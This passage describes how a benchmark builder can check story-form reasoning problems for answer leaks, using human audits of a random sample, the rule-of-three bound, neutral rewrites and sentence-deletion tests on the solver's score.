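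The builder should also have people read a random sample of the finished questions. If they find no leaks in n questions, the true leak rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 clean questions suggest a rate under 1%. The builder can then use partial-input tests to look for cues that can't be seen in any single question.

To check for leaks, the builder writes a neutral version of each problem from fixed sentences that state only the listed facts, and runs the solver several times on both versions. A higher score on the stories may only mean that they are easier to read, so the builder should also rerun the solver after deleting only a suspect sentence, such as the one about the clock waiting until next year. If the score falls and the shorter story is still faithful to the problem, the deleted sentence was supplying some of the reasoning the solver was meant to do.
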